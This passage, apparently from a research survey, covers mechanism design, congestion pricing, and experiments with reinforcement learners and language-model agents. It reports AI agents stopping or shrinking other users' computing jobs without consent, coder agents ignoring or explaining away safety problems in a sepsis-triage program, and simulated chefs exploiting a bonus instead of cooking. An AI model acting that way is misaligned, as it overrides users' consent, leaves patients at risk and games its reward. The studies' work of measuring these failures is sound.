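The planner needs to observe current traffic, but doesn't need reports from drivers or a record of who is driving. It also needs to know how traffic affects delay and how much an hour of delay costs in money. Sandholm's result also assumes that private tastes, such as how much a driver enjoys the view, don't change how much that driver dislikes congestion. If they did, the right toll would depend on which drivers were on the road as well as how many.

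### Payments when information arrives over time

In many systems, agents keep learning about their own preferences, and a report today affects later decisions. In Susan Athey and Ilya Segal's team mechanism (2013), agents report their new information at each step. The planner chooses the action with the highest expected discounted welfare and pays each agent the sum of the others' payoffs for that step, as implied by their reports. If the others report honestly, an agent's own payoffs plus these payments add up to discounted welfare, so it does best by reporting honestly too. However, with n agents, the total payments are n − 1 times welfare.

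Athey and Segal also found a way to balance the budget. They pay each agent only for the change that its latest report makes to the others' expected future payoffs. Suppose an agent is equally likely to report good or bad news, and the others expect 8 after good news and 4 after bad. The agent receives 2 for good news and pays 2 for bad news. The gap between the two payments is still 4, which matches the gap in the others' payoffs, so the agent's incentive is unchanged. But an honest agent's payments now average zero whatever the others report, so the others can fund them without gaining a reason to lie.

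Dirk Bergemann and Juuso Välimäki's dynamic pivot mechanism (2010) extends Clarke's payment to cover future losses. Suppose an agent can gain 5 by using up a resource that would otherwise give the other agents 1 at every step forever. With γ = 0.9, the others would lose a discounted total of 10. If the agent were charged only for the current step's loss, it would pay 1 and use up the resource, and welfare would fall by 5. The dynamic pivot mechanism charges the full 10, so the agent uses up the resource only if doing so is worth more than 10 to it.

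| Mechanism | When honesty is best | Budget | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team mechanism | If the others are honest, whatever their current information | The planner pays out large sums | Agents gain from the payments if the others' payoffs are positive |
| Balanced team mechanism | On average, if the others are honest | Payments add up to zero | Agents stay if they are patient enough and their information keeps changing |
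| Dynamic pivot mechanism | If the others are honest, whatever their current information | The planner never pays out more than it takes in | No honest agent gains by leaving |

All three require that one agent's private information not directly change what outcomes are worth to another. The balanced and pivot versions also require the agents' information to be independent. None protects against agents who coordinate their reports.

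### Paying contributors from a fixed budget

If a platform divides a fixed budget among contributors by Shapley shares, there may be no pure equilibrium (see the section on one-shot games). Anagnostides and colleagues prove this with a four-agent example. In one version, the budget is 60 and agents 1 to 4 have costs of 15, 10, 12 and 20. Agent 3 always takes part, but whatever the other three choose, at least one of them would gain by switching.

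| Taking part | Next move | Mover's payment if it takes part | Mover's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | Agent 2 joins | 10.38 | 10 |
| 1, 2, 3 | Agent 1 leaves | 14.62 | 15 |
| 2, 3 | Agent 4 joins | 20.50 | 20 |
| 2, 3, 4 | Agent 2 leaves | 9.50 | 10 |
| 3, 4 | Agent 1 joins | 15.38 | 15 |
| 1, 3, 4 | Agent 4 leaves | 19.62 | 20 |

After the last move, only agents 1 and 3 are taking part, and the cycle starts again. Under the alternative rule from that section, which pays each agent for the value that would be lost without it, agents 1 and 3 stay and nobody else joins. Together they produce 87% of what all four would.

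The objective in this work is the value the platform receives, without subtracting the contributors' costs. If returns diminish, extra contributors never reduce the value, and no cost exceeds a tenth of the budget, then every pure equilibrium under this second rule achieves at least 47% of the best value that a planner who knew all the costs could buy. The guarantee approaches half as the largest cost shrinks relative to the budget, and no deterministic rule that ignores costs can guarantee more than half.

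The number of improving moves needed to reach an equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of agents, so Anagnostides and colleagues also study agents that use no-regret learning. Under the same limit on costs, these agents' average value is at least 40% of the best possible. This holds under Shapley payments too, even when there is no equilibrium. The Shapley result matters in practice because Parallel, which is building a search engine for AI agents, has launched a scheme that pays publishers according to estimated Shapley values.

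These guarantees fail if some contributors make the platform worse. If taking part can cost a contributor nothing, no rule that stays within the budget and never fines anyone can guarantee any fraction of the best value.

### Bangalore: charging by the time of travel

Road pricing is the closest field test of payments that reflect harm to others. *Peak-Hour Road Congestion Pricing* (Kreindler, 2024) reports an experiment with 497 commuters in Bangalore. Surveyors recruited them at petrol stations, and their phones recorded their trips. For three weeks, some commuters faced a charge per kilometre each morning and evening. The charge rose for an hour, stayed at its peak for an hour and fell for an hour. The peak was 12 rupees per kilometre for one group and 24 for another, and the comparison groups paid nothing.

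The 24-rupee group moved its trips to cheaper times, which cut a daily index of the trips' rates by 13%. The 12-rupee charge had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. People who travelled before the morning peak left about four minutes earlier. The number of trips barely changed, but participants also paid a fee on days when they made no trips, so the experiment can't show how many trips a real charge would prevent.

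Kreindler also charged some commuters a flat fee for driving through a small area on their usual route. In the first week, commuters who faced the fee took a detour on 40% of their trips, compared with 12% for those who would face it later. He estimated from these choices that commuters valued an hour of driving time at 595 rupees, 3.6 times the average hourly wage. The estimate is fragile because it would fall to 29 rupees if half the participants had ignored the charges, and about half of the treated participants surveyed couldn't remember features of their treatment.

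Kreindler measured the harm to others by combining about 140,000 recorded trips with travel times from Google Maps. An extra seven-kilometre trip adds 14.6 minutes to the city's total driving time at 9 a.m., compared with 1.3 minutes at 7 a.m. At 595 rupees an hour, the 9 a.m. delay costs about 21 rupees per kilometre. His simulation of the best charges also counts disruption to people's schedules, and its highest rate is about 25 rupees per kilometre. The 24-rupee charge was therefore close to the estimated cost to others at the peak, and the 12-rupee charge was about half of it.

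Even the best charges achieve little in the simulation. The average trip falls from 37.5 to 35 minutes, but less convenient departure times cancel about two thirds of that benefit. The remaining gain is 2.3% of the cost of a trip, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3% to 9.1%. Commuters shift their trips by only a few minutes, and a trip causes almost as much delay a few minutes earlier or later. If delay rose more steeply with traffic, as its 1.5th power, the gain would be 11.6%. Peak-hour commuters lose overall, even when the revenue is shared equally.

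The experiment shows how individual drivers respond to a price close to their external cost while everyone else's traffic stays the same. A few hundred drivers can't noticeably change congestion in Bangalore, so the estimates of the citywide equilibrium and the welfare gain come from Kreindler's model.

### New York: charging a whole district

New York's congestion charge was large enough to change traffic. Since 5 January 2025, most cars have paid $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street during peak hours, and the toll will rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) estimates the toll's effect with Google Maps data and a "synthetic control", a combination of other large US cities used to predict how New York's traffic would have changed without the toll.

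Speeds in the zone rose by 11%. In *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025) had used the first two months of data to estimate a 15% rise. Traffic outside the zone also sped up, especially on roads leading to it. Economists had been unsure whether drivers avoiding the toll would slow those roads down.

In the draft slides *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues calculated who gained from the pricing. They valued time at $40 an hour and left out the benefits of spending the revenue.

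| Private car trips per day | Number | Hours saved | Gain to drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| With toll | 274,000 | 12,780 | −$1.7 million |
| Without toll | 27.3 million | 89,930 | +$3.6 million |

The average tolled trip cost $7.90 and saved just under three minutes, worth about $1.90. The average untolled trip saved about 12 seconds. As in Pigou's network, drivers who pay the toll need some benefit from the revenue to be better off. New York spends the revenue on public transport.

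The toll is well below most estimates of the right level. Before the launch, Hierons estimated that the best flat toll for lower Manhattan was $16.38 in 2024 dollars, so the $9 toll is about 55% of that. Even the $16.38 toll would achieve only 35% of the gains from pricing every road separately. In *A Congestion Toll New York Can Live With*, a 2023 report for a foundation that supports congestion pricing, Komanoff and Wagner estimated that for most of the day a car's inbound trip alone costs other drivers more than $30. Their figure isn't directly comparable with Hierons's, because it measures the harm from one more car in existing traffic, while the best toll reflects the harm that remains after the toll has thinned the traffic. In Pigou's example, the first harm is 1 hour and the second is half an hour.

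The gap between the toll and the external cost also varies by vehicle. In *Effective and Equitable Congestion Pricing*, Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) point out that a commuter who drives in and out pays $4.50 per trip, while a taxi passenger pays $0.75 for a trip that may cause as much congestion. Private cars make up only about a third of the traffic in the zone. Ostrovsky and Yang propose charging taxis and delivery vehicles per trip or per mile at peak times. A charge that exactly matched the external cost would have to vary with the street, the hour, the weather and nearby accidents, and would require tracking every car. State law also forbids charging passenger cars more than once a day for entering the zone.

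New York's results show that an approximate charge in the right direction raised speeds across a real road network. This conclusion assumes that the other cities are a good guide to what New York's traffic would have done without the charge. The results can't show whether drivers would reach the efficient state under an exact charge, because nobody has imposed one.

Congestion also does harm beyond delaying other drivers. Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026), in *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time*, compared areas near the zone's boundary and found that the toll reduced ambulance response times by 5–6%. They note that cost-benefit studies of congestion pricing leave out this benefit, so a toll based on those studies would be too low even if it exactly matched the delay to other drivers.

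## Simulations with reinforcement learners

In a simulation, the designer sets each agent's entire payoff and can measure welfare directly, which nobody has done on a real road network. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center began such experiments in the late 1990s with internet traffic routing.

### Routing packets

In *Using Collective Intelligence to Route Internet Traffic*, Wolpert, Tumer and Frank simulated two small networks and tried to minimise the total delay of all packets. At each step, every router adds up the traffic it has received and chooses where to send it next. Delay rises with the cube of the load at two of the routers, but only with its logarithm at a third. A selfish router sends its traffic along the quickest path for that traffic and ignores the delay this adds to other traffic.

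Each learning agent was a router paired with a final destination. All the agents serving one destination shared a difference reward, which penalized them for the delay their traffic added to the whole network. In one version, every router knew the recent load at every other router. In the second, each agent estimated from past experience how its choices affected the reward. Each packet carried a running total of the penalties from the routers it had passed through, and its destination sent the total back to them.

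The table gives the average delay per packet over 50 runs.

| Network and load | Selfish, loads known | Difference reward, loads known | Difference reward, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, light | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| A, medium | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| A, heavy | 2.17 | 1.93 | 2.06 |
| B, light | 2.13 | 1.92 | 2.05 |
| B, medium | 4.37 | 3.96 | 4.19 |
| B, heavy | 6.94 | 6.35 | 6.82 |

Wolpert and colleagues report that the estimating routers were at least 36% better than any learned form of shortest-path routing. This figure is the average share of the gap between the first two columns that these routers closed. Delay fell by only 2–6%, compared with 9–15% when the routers knew the loads.

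The shortfall in the last column combines estimation error with the effect of deliberately selfish choices, and the experiment can't separate the two. To be cautious, the researchers had the estimating routers choose at random between the path they had learned to prefer and the selfish path. The experiment also didn't include the team reward, so it shows that a designed payoff can beat a selfish one, but not which designed payoff is best.

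### Choosing a night

A second NASA experiment did include the team reward. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, had 60 agents choose each week when to visit a bar. A night with y visitors adds

y · exp(−y/c)

to welfare, which is highest when y = c and falls towards zero as the bar gets crowded. In the simplest version, each agent picks one of seven nights and c is 3. The best outcome has three agents on each of six nights and the other 42 crammed into the seventh, for a total of about 6.6. If each agent received an equal share of its night's welfare, agents would keep moving to quieter nights until they were almost evenly spread, and welfare would be about 3.5.

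The experiment compared the team reward with difference rewards under three defaults: staying at home, attending every night, and an "average" action that spreads the agent's attendance over the week. Welfare is an exact potential under all four rules, so any difference in results must come from how easily the agents learn. The researchers averaged 20 runs for each of six versions of the problem, in which agents attended between one and six nights a week. For each rule, they used the level of random exploration that worked best.

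The average default did well in every version. The default of staying at home did slightly worse as the number of nights rose. Attending every night was a poor default when agents went out only once or twice a week, because the subtracted term included six nights whose attendance depended mostly on other agents. It caught up when agents attended six nights, because the default was close to what they did. The team reward did poorly throughout, and its results fell most as the number of nights rose.

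In the one-night version, the defaults also differ in the information they require. An agent's staying-at-home reward depends only on attendance on its own night, while the team reward and the average default require attendance figures for all seven. The staying-at-home reward is still accurate, because welfare is a sum over nights and an agent's absence changes only the night it would have attended. The agents also faced the same choice every week, with no state to carry forward.

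### Collecting tokens over time

Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert, in *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, extended the comparison to sequences of moves. Agents walk around a grid and pick up tokens worth between 0 and 1. Once an agent takes a token, it is unavailable for the rest of the episode. Welfare is the total value collected. One set of runs had 10 agents on 100 squares for 10 steps, and another had 100 agents on 1,024 squares for 32 steps.

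Agents rewarded only for their own tokens did worse than agents moving at random, because they all learned to head for the same valuable tokens. The team reward worked better, but learning was slow, especially with 100 agents. Ten agents trained on the difference reward, with absence as the default, came close to the best possible total. With very few agents, even the selfish reward gave acceptable results, because the agents seldom got in one another's way.

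The difference reward accounts for tokens that a teammate would have collected later. In a small example, agent 2 can take a token worth 10 at the first step, but agent 1 would have reached it at the second step anyway. Agent 2 receives 10 at the first step and −10 at the second, because the team would have collected the 10 then without agent 2, so its total is zero. If agent 2 walks the other way and takes a token worth 5, its total is 5, and the team collects 15 instead of 10.

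This is the difference between whole futures described in the section on changing states, spread over the steps of an episode. Keeping the other agents' recorded moves is safe here because each agent sees only its own position.

Tumer and colleagues also tested a rough version of the aristocrat utility, which subtracts average welfare over the agent's possible actions. Ten steps with four moves each allow about a million sequences, too many to average over, so they averaged only over the four moves available at the latest step, with equal weights. The squares those moves lead to depend on where the agent went earlier, so its past moves affect the baseline and the match with welfare is no longer exact. This did little harm in this task, since the agents still did almost as well as possible, though no better than with the simpler difference reward.

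### Who gets the credit

Training can also fail completely when payoffs match welfare exactly, if the agents never receive a reward. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, trained two simulated chefs in Overcooked, a cooking game often used to test cooperation. In one kitchen, a counter separates the chefs, so one must pass ingredients across for the other to cook. A delivered three-onion soup earns 20, which the chefs split equally. Each chef's payoff is therefore half of welfare, so the two always rank policies the same way. Yet in five training runs with this payoff alone, the final policies earned nothing, because both chefs must complete a long series of steps correctly before either receives a reward.

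Designers usually respond by adding bonuses for intermediate steps, which can change the incentives. The game's standard bonuses include 3 for putting an ingredient in the pot and 5 for picking up a cooked soup, and each goes to the chef who takes that step. In 150 test episodes after training with these bonuses, the chefs delivered 407 soups, none matching the order. All but 21 contained a single onion. The chefs had learned to collect the bonus for picking up soup.

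Urgun and Gungor had a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, write the bonuses as a short program, then measured the incentives that the program created. In Overcooked, they replayed recorded situations with a chef either acting or standing still, while the partner did nothing in both cases. If the chef got more reward for starting an invalid recipe than for standing still, this result identified which part of the program the language model had to repair. This tests unilateral deviations, but it covers only single steps and checks only whether each change in reward has the right sign.

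The simulations compared five payoff rules in two kitchens and in a foraging game where two agents must lift each piece of food together. The table gives average task returns over five training runs. In foraging, the highest possible return is 1.

| Payoff rule | Divided kitchen | Separate kitchens | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Bonuses designed by hand | 65.6 | 194.8 | 0.66 |
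| Bonuses written by the model from training records | 65.1 | 345.3 | 0.74 |
| The same model with tools for analysis and trial runs | 37.3 | 372.1 | 0.75 |
| The same model and tools, plus measured incentives | 87.2 | 380.4 | 0.88 |

The measured incentives gave the highest average in every task, but the evidence for this ranking is weak. In the divided kitchen, the 95% interval for the gain over the hand-designed bonuses runs from −8.8 to 50.3. Also, the language model searched for a reward only once for each method in each task. When training lasted twice as long, the lead over the bonuses written from training records shrank to 4.9, and the interval for that lead also includes zero.

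Removing bad incentives was not enough. In single development runs, penalising invalid soups left the return at zero. Adding a shared bonus for useful ingredients raised it to 110.7, and further changes, including credit for the chef who supplied the ingredients, brought it to 128.7.

A separate test gives much clearer evidence about who should receive a bonus. Under the repaired reward, an ingredient placed in the pot earned 4.5 for the cook and 1.5 for the supplier. Urgun and Gungor gave the whole 6 to the cook instead. This kept the team's total reward for each placement the same but changed what each chef gained from changing its own behaviour. The supplier stopped supplying, and useful placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode. The average return fell by 67.7 points to 0.4, with a drop in every run.

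The chefs shared one policy network, but each kept its own reward during training. If a learning method adds the rewards together before training, how they are divided between the chefs makes no difference. The study measured only how well the chefs cooked, not how closely either set of bonuses matched discounted welfare.

### Covering treasure and merging traffic

The covering-game simulation from the section on worst cases, where all three payoff rules reached about the same welfare, also shows that the bounds in the learning theorems can be far higher than the number of runs needed. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound that depends on how rarely a robot might visit a square, and for this grid the bound is more than 10⁵⁶ runs. In practice, 40 rounds of 800 runs and another 50,000 exploratory runs were enough.

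*Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Liu, 2026) simulates a vehicle merging from a ramp into a lane with eight other vehicles. Each vehicle's payoff combines its own speed and comfort terms with a penalty for every other vehicle it comes dangerously close to. Both vehicles in a pair receive the same penalty. The potential differs from total welfare because it counts each pair's penalty once, while the sum of all payoffs counts it twice.

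For example, suppose a driver who brakes loses 3 in speed and comfort, but braking reduces the penalty by 2 for that driver and by 2 for the driver ahead. Total welfare rises by 1, but the braking driver's payoff and the potential both fall by 1, so neither a selfish driver nor a planner who maximises the potential would choose to brake. The designer could fix this by doubling the pair penalties in each vehicle's payoff, because the potential would then equal the original total welfare.

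Yan and Liu trained a single network, shared by all the vehicles, to raise the potential directly, rather than training nine self-interested learners. They compared it with a network trained alone in traffic that followed a standard car-following model, using 500 starting positions and five training runs. When the other vehicles used the shared network, neither network had a collision. The shared network kept a larger minimum distance on average, 40.7 metres compared with 30.2, and braked and accelerated far less.

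When the other vehicles held a constant speed and ignored the merge, both networks collided in about 3% of cases. In 100 merges based on recorded motorway traffic, the network trained alone had 3.6 collisions on average, while the shared network and the human drivers had none. The human drivers were faster than the shared network, averaging 7.9 metres per second compared with 7.1, but left smaller gaps.

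The study doesn't report total welfare or test the doubled penalties, so it can't show how much welfare is lost by counting each pair only once. The proof assumes that one vehicle's change of policy leaves the others' paths unchanged. But the trained network takes in the distance and speed of neighbouring vehicles, so the others react, like the robot that follows its neighbour in the section on changing states. The potential may therefore not be exact for the policies that Yan and Liu tested.

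### How close a game is to having a potential

Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, asked whether learning still works in games that have no exact potential. They split each one-shot game into the potential and harmonic parts that Candogan and colleagues defined. Let p measure the size of the payoff changes in the potential part, as the square root of the sum of their squares over all unilateral deviations, and let h be the same for the harmonic part. Their score, "potentialness", is

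p / (p + h).

The score is 1 for a game with an exact potential and 0 for a purely harmonic game such as matching pennies. Suppose two drivers each choose between two roads, and one loses 2 if they share a road while the other loses nothing. The game's potential and harmonic parts are then equally large, so the score is 0.5.

Bichler and colleagues generated a million games for each combination of agents and actions they studied, drawing every payoff at random between 0 and 1. As they added agents or actions, the average score and the spread of scores both fell. Games with higher scores were more likely to have a strict pure equilibrium, in which every agent would lose by deviating.

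They then ran a standard learning algorithm, online mirror descent, which shifts probability towards actions with higher expected payoffs. Every agent started by choosing uniformly at random, and all updated at the same time for up to 2,000 rounds. A run counted as converged only if no agent could raise its payoff by more than about one part in a hundred million. Learning rarely converged in games with scores below 0.4 and usually converged in games with scores above 0.6.

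The convergence test included only games with a strict pure equilibrium, since this algorithm can't settle anywhere else. Games with low scores less often have such an equilibrium, and when they do, learners reach it less often. When Bichler and colleagues used 25 random starting points per game, the average pattern was the same, but games with similar scores differed widely in how often learning converged.

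The results for auctions were similar. In an all-pay auction, even the losers pay. If the bidders know one another's values, this auction has a low score and no pure equilibrium, and learning fails. First-price and second-price auctions score much higher, and learning converges. When the researchers varied the weights on the potential and harmonic parts of each game, learning began to converge where a strict pure equilibrium appeared. The score at which this happened differed between games, so 0.4 and 0.6 are not general limits.

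Giving each bidder in the all-pay auction a private value, with two or four possible values, raised the score and created a pure equilibrium. In the four-value version, the learners converged to that equilibrium.

The score measures how well learning converges, not welfare. The prisoner's dilemma scores 1.00 both with its original payoffs, which lead to mutual defection, and with the team reward, which leads to mutual cooperation.

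The score also differs from the mismatch α, even when the potential is welfare. Doubling every payoff and the potential doubles α but leaves the score unchanged. The score also pools all deviations, so one large gap can have little effect on it when there are thousands of small ones.

Computing the score becomes impractical for large systems. Four agents with five actions each have 5,000 pairs of outcomes that differ in one agent's action, and the calculation uses a matrix with 25 million entries. With ten such agents, the matrix would have about 4 × 10¹⁶ entries. Scores fall as random games get larger, but a designer who sets the payoffs can avoid this by using the team reward, which scores 1 for any number of agents.

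For games with a changing state, the values of α that Guo and colleagues computed grew more slowly with γ than their bound (see the section on approximate matches). But they computed α for the best-fitting potential, which may not be discounted collective welfare, so the mismatch with welfare could be larger.

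## Experiments with people and with language models

Simulated learners respond only to their payoffs because their learning rules have no other input. People make mistakes and care about more than their own winnings, and a language model may respond to the wording of a request as much as to the payoffs it describes. Experiments with people and language models show where the theorems' assumptions about agents hold, although most of these experiments made only rough changes to the payoffs or none at all.

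### People in the traveller's dilemma

Capra, Goeree and colleagues (1999), in *Anomalous Behavior in a Traveler's Dilemma?*, ran a laboratory experiment on the undercutting game from the section on approximate matches. The size of the bonus and penalty strongly affected how people played, although the game's only equilibrium is the same whatever the size. As summarised in Vecon Lab's *Traveler's Dilemma Game* (2014), an introduction to an online version, claims can be far from the equilibrium when the penalty is low, and they converge to it when the penalty is high.

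Noisy choice explains this pattern better than exact equilibrium does. Suppose people choose as in log-linear learning, so that they make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff, and each knows that the other also chooses noisily. With claims from 2 to 100, a traveller who claims 100 instead of 2 loses the penalty if the other claims 2, and gains 98 minus the penalty if the other claims 100. The table compares two penalties.

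| | Penalty of 2 | Penalty of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Only pure equilibrium | Both claim 2 | Both claim 2 |
| Mismatch α with the lower claim | 4 | 100 |
| How likely the other must be to claim 100, rather than 2, for 100 to beat 2 | More than 2% | More than 51% |
| Best claim if the other picks at random | 96 or 97 | 2 |

When the penalty is small, a slight doubt about what the other traveller will claim is enough to justify a high claim, and high claims by one traveller give the other more reason to claim high too. The same doubt has no effect when the penalty is large. Exact equilibrium assumes there is no such doubt, so it predicts the same claims for both penalties.

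People facing a low penalty often don't undercut each other all the way down to 2, so the worst case is too pessimistic for them. But noise in people's choices can also weaken a well-designed payoff. If a choice changes welfare very little, a payment equal to the change will also be very small, and a noisy chooser may ignore it.

People seem to respond mainly to their own stakes, as the theorems assume. *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma* describes a test that changed each player's stakes, the bonus and penalty, separately. The change in a player's own stakes explained the whole effect that changing both players' stakes had on claims. But when a player's own stakes were low, raising the other player's stakes lowered claims, which makes sense if people expect a rival with more at stake to undercut them.

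### Language models in one-shot games

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models, the newest from December 2025, on 1,535 short scenarios about AI risk. Each scenario is built on one of six two-player games. In one prisoner's dilemma, two defence ministers decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their development. The model advises one minister and a copy of it advises the other. The models missed the highest total payoff in 39% of scenarios.

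In the prisoner's dilemma scenarios, both copies cooperated 47% of the time on average, ranging from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story and showed 14 of the models only a payoff table with actions labelled A and B, mutual cooperation fell from about 50% to 3%, and mutual defection rose from about 29% to 91%. Even Claude 4.5 Opus almost always defected in this version.

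In this game, most models behave like the self-interested agents of the theorems when given a bare payoff table, but often don't when the same incentives are part of a story. A designer who tests a payoff rule on tables of numbers could therefore misjudge how the same models will respond to it at work.

The models also had trouble when a good equilibrium was available. In the stag hunt, both players do best by taking a risk together, but playing safe together is an equilibrium too. Pairs reached an equilibrium in 76% of these scenarios and the better one in 57%, so they settled on the worse one in about a fifth.

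### Telling a model that its payoffs have changed

Cobben and colleagues then added a few sentences to each prompt to imitate five interventions. Each addition named an action, usually the one the model would take in the outcome with the highest total payoff.

| Intervention | What the added text describes | Change to the model's side's own payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Message | The other party says it will take its named action | None |
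| Contract | The other party has bound itself to its named action | None |
| Mediator | An independent expert recommends the model's named action | None |
| Penalty | Both parties have agreed to pay if they don't take their named actions | Other actions become worse |
| Payment | The other party offers money for the model's named action | The named action becomes better |

The share of welfare-maximising choices rose by 0.03 with contracts and by 0.31 with a mediator, and the gains for the other three were in between. In an earlier version of the study, with 2,009 scenarios, the gains ranged from 0.13 to 0.18, so the sizes of these effects are less certain than their direction.

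The most effective intervention was the mediator, which recommends the desired action without changing any payoffs. The gain may show only that models tend to follow advice from a respected source. Contracts had a weak effect, as payoff theory would predict in a prisoner's dilemma. A promise from the other player removes the risk of being the only one to cooperate, but defecting against a player who is certain to cooperate still yields 5 instead of 3.

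Payments and penalties are the closest to the payoff rules in the theorems. The share of choices that formed an equilibrium fell by 0.05 under payments and by 0.02 under penalties. Cobben and colleagues checked for equilibria using the payoffs of the original scenario, so these drops don't show that the models ignored their incentives. Suppose a payment of 4 for cooperating persuades both players of a prisoner's dilemma to cooperate. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium once the payment is included, but the only equilibrium of the original game is mutual defection, so the score falls even though the payment worked.

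The prompts also leave the payment amounts vague. The standard text offers "a substantial monetary transfer" and adds that this makes the named action the most profitable. A model may comply because of the payment or just because of that statement. Without an amount, nobody can check whether the change in the model's payoff equals the change in welfare, as an exact potential requires.

Contracts that set actual payments give clearer evidence. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of supporting cooperation in four social dilemmas. Recent models consistently defected when they played once without any support. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* gives the average scores. Without support, the average was 0.072, close to the score when everyone defects. Repeating the game raised it to 0.587, a mediator that could act for the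 players raised it to 0.695, and contracts, under which players agree on payments that depend on the outcome, raised it to 0.801.

A "contract" binds the other party in *GT-HarmBench* but changes what both players earn in *CoopEval*. This may explain much of the difference in results.

Payments between players are budget-balanced, so they usually can't make each player's incentives match collective welfare exactly, but they can still lead players to cooperate. In the report's prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player promises to pay the other 3 for cooperating. A player who cooperates then gets 3 whatever the other does, while a player who defects gets 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Cooperating therefore raises a player's own payoff by 1 against a cooperator and 2 against a defector, compared with welfare gains of 1 and 3, and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium.

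### Teams that share a goal

Agents that share an objective can still neglect it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had language models build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. A single agent did one version of the task, and a team of a manager and eight coders did the other, all running on the same model. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

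No program could do both. The test set had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 at $500 each brings the average cost per patient to $1,445.

Programs built by teams caught a smaller share of the cases than programs built by a single agent. The gap was 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On another of the study's tasks, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so stronger models did not always have larger gaps.

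Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the shortfall to diffusion of responsibility. Each coder worked on one module. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole system was safe, and when they did see a problem they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else.

Having the coders review one another's work didn't close the gap, and neither did telling each coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety. A group chat helped only partly, and only with some models. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked for three of the five models. The only fix that worked reliably was combining a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

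These agents had a common objective and no separate payoffs, so the study doesn't test payoff matching. The team already had something like the theory's team reward, at least in words. The problem was that the coders acted on their module assignments instead of the shared goal. A difference reward could make each coder's effect on the whole system easier to see, but only if the coders learned from it.

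The fall in safety also doesn't directly measure lost welfare. Catching fewer cases usually meant spending less, and the researchers used the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the standard. Most people would agree that missing fatal cases to save money is worse, but the study doesn't combine safety and cost into one number.

### Agents that each serve a different user

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied a situation closer to the one payoff design is meant for. Each agent served its own user, the agents had no built-in common goal, and all the users drew on one limited resource. They compared this arrangement with a single coordinator that served all the users.

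In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Paliskara and colleagues scored the value of the finished jobs as a percentage of the highest possible value. In another environment, four users wanted their code changes merged before a deadline.

| Average percentage of the best achievable value | Separate agents that can talk | Single coordinator |
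|---|---|---|
| Shared budget, Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 64 |
| Shared budget, Claude Sonnet 5 | 12 | 32 |
| Merge deadline, Claude Opus 5 | 81 | 92 |
| Merge deadline, Claude Sonnet 5 | 78 | 93 |

Separate agents with no way to talk did far worse on the shared budget, at 7% for Opus 5 and 2% for Sonnet 5.

GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. This behaviour partly fits a tragedy of the commons, in which each agent takes what it can for its own user, but runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

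Much of the loss seems to have come from inaction. As the groups grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. An agent that never acts isn't serving its own user well, let alone the group, and a selfish payoff maximiser would have acted.

Something similar happened in an environment where agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded 70% of the time and the coordinator 85%. In 80% of the teams' failures, some agent had every relevant fact by the end but still hadn't booked the patient in time. Firmer instructions, such as never to send an urgent patient elsewhere, raised the Opus 5 team's success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

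The agents here did have different objectives, so a mismatch with welfare may explain part of the gap. The experiment can't isolate that part, because the coordinator not only has a different objective from the team but also sees every request at once and doesn't have to negotiate. Isolating the effect of the objective would require separate agents with the same information and tools, some working for their own users and others for total welfare.

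One result from the merge queue is close to this. Opus 5 agents that were told the release manager's order of priorities but had no leader did about as well as teams that had both, which reached 97% of the best value. These agents mostly needed to know the collective objective. But the instruction gave them both information and a goal, and it did not change any agent's reward.

### Scoring each agent's contribution

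None of these experiments aimed to give a language-model agent a reward equal to the change in welfare it caused. Doing so would require estimating each agent's contribution and finding a way for that estimate to affect what the agent does.

*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (Eslami, 2026) uses estimated contributions to decide which agents to call on. A simple version adds one agent at a time, always the one expected to add the most value, and stops when the next agent would add less than it costs to run. In a simulation with eight artificial agents, this rule called on about two of them and achieved 99.5% of the best possible value after costs, compared with 38.8% for calling on all eight. The rule achieved as little as 66% when the estimates were noisy or when agents' contributions did not have diminishing returns.

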